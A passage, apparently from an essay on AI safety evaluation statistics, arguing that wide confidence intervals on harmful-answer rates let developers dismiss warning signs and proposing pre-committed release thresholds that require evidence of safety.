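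The third objection is that wide intervals make it easy to dismiss warning signs. Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 3 of 100 independent prompts and a new one to 8 of another 100. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 11.3. A developer could report no significant increase and release the new model. If the prompts were related, correcting for that would widen the interval and make this excuse easier to use.

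But an interval that includes zero doesn't show that nothing changed, and this one also includes an increase of 11 points. The solution is to require evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger. If the developer had committed beforehand to release the model only if the interval ruled out an increase of more than 2 points, the same result would block the release, and a wider interval would make release harder. Warning signs that amount to a possibility claim don't depend on an interval, so nobody could dismiss the July incident by arguing that 43 runs were too few.

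Such a rule only works if someone other than the developer can enforce it, or if the developer keeps to it when a release is at stake. The developer may also set the limit and be able to move it later. For very rare harms, the rule could block almost every model, since ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes nearly 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The rule also gives developers a reason to prefer narrow claims, which have narrower intervals. "Harmful according to this judge on these prompts" is a legitimate claim, but shortening it to "harmful" in a headline generalises to judges and prompts that the error bar doesn't cover.
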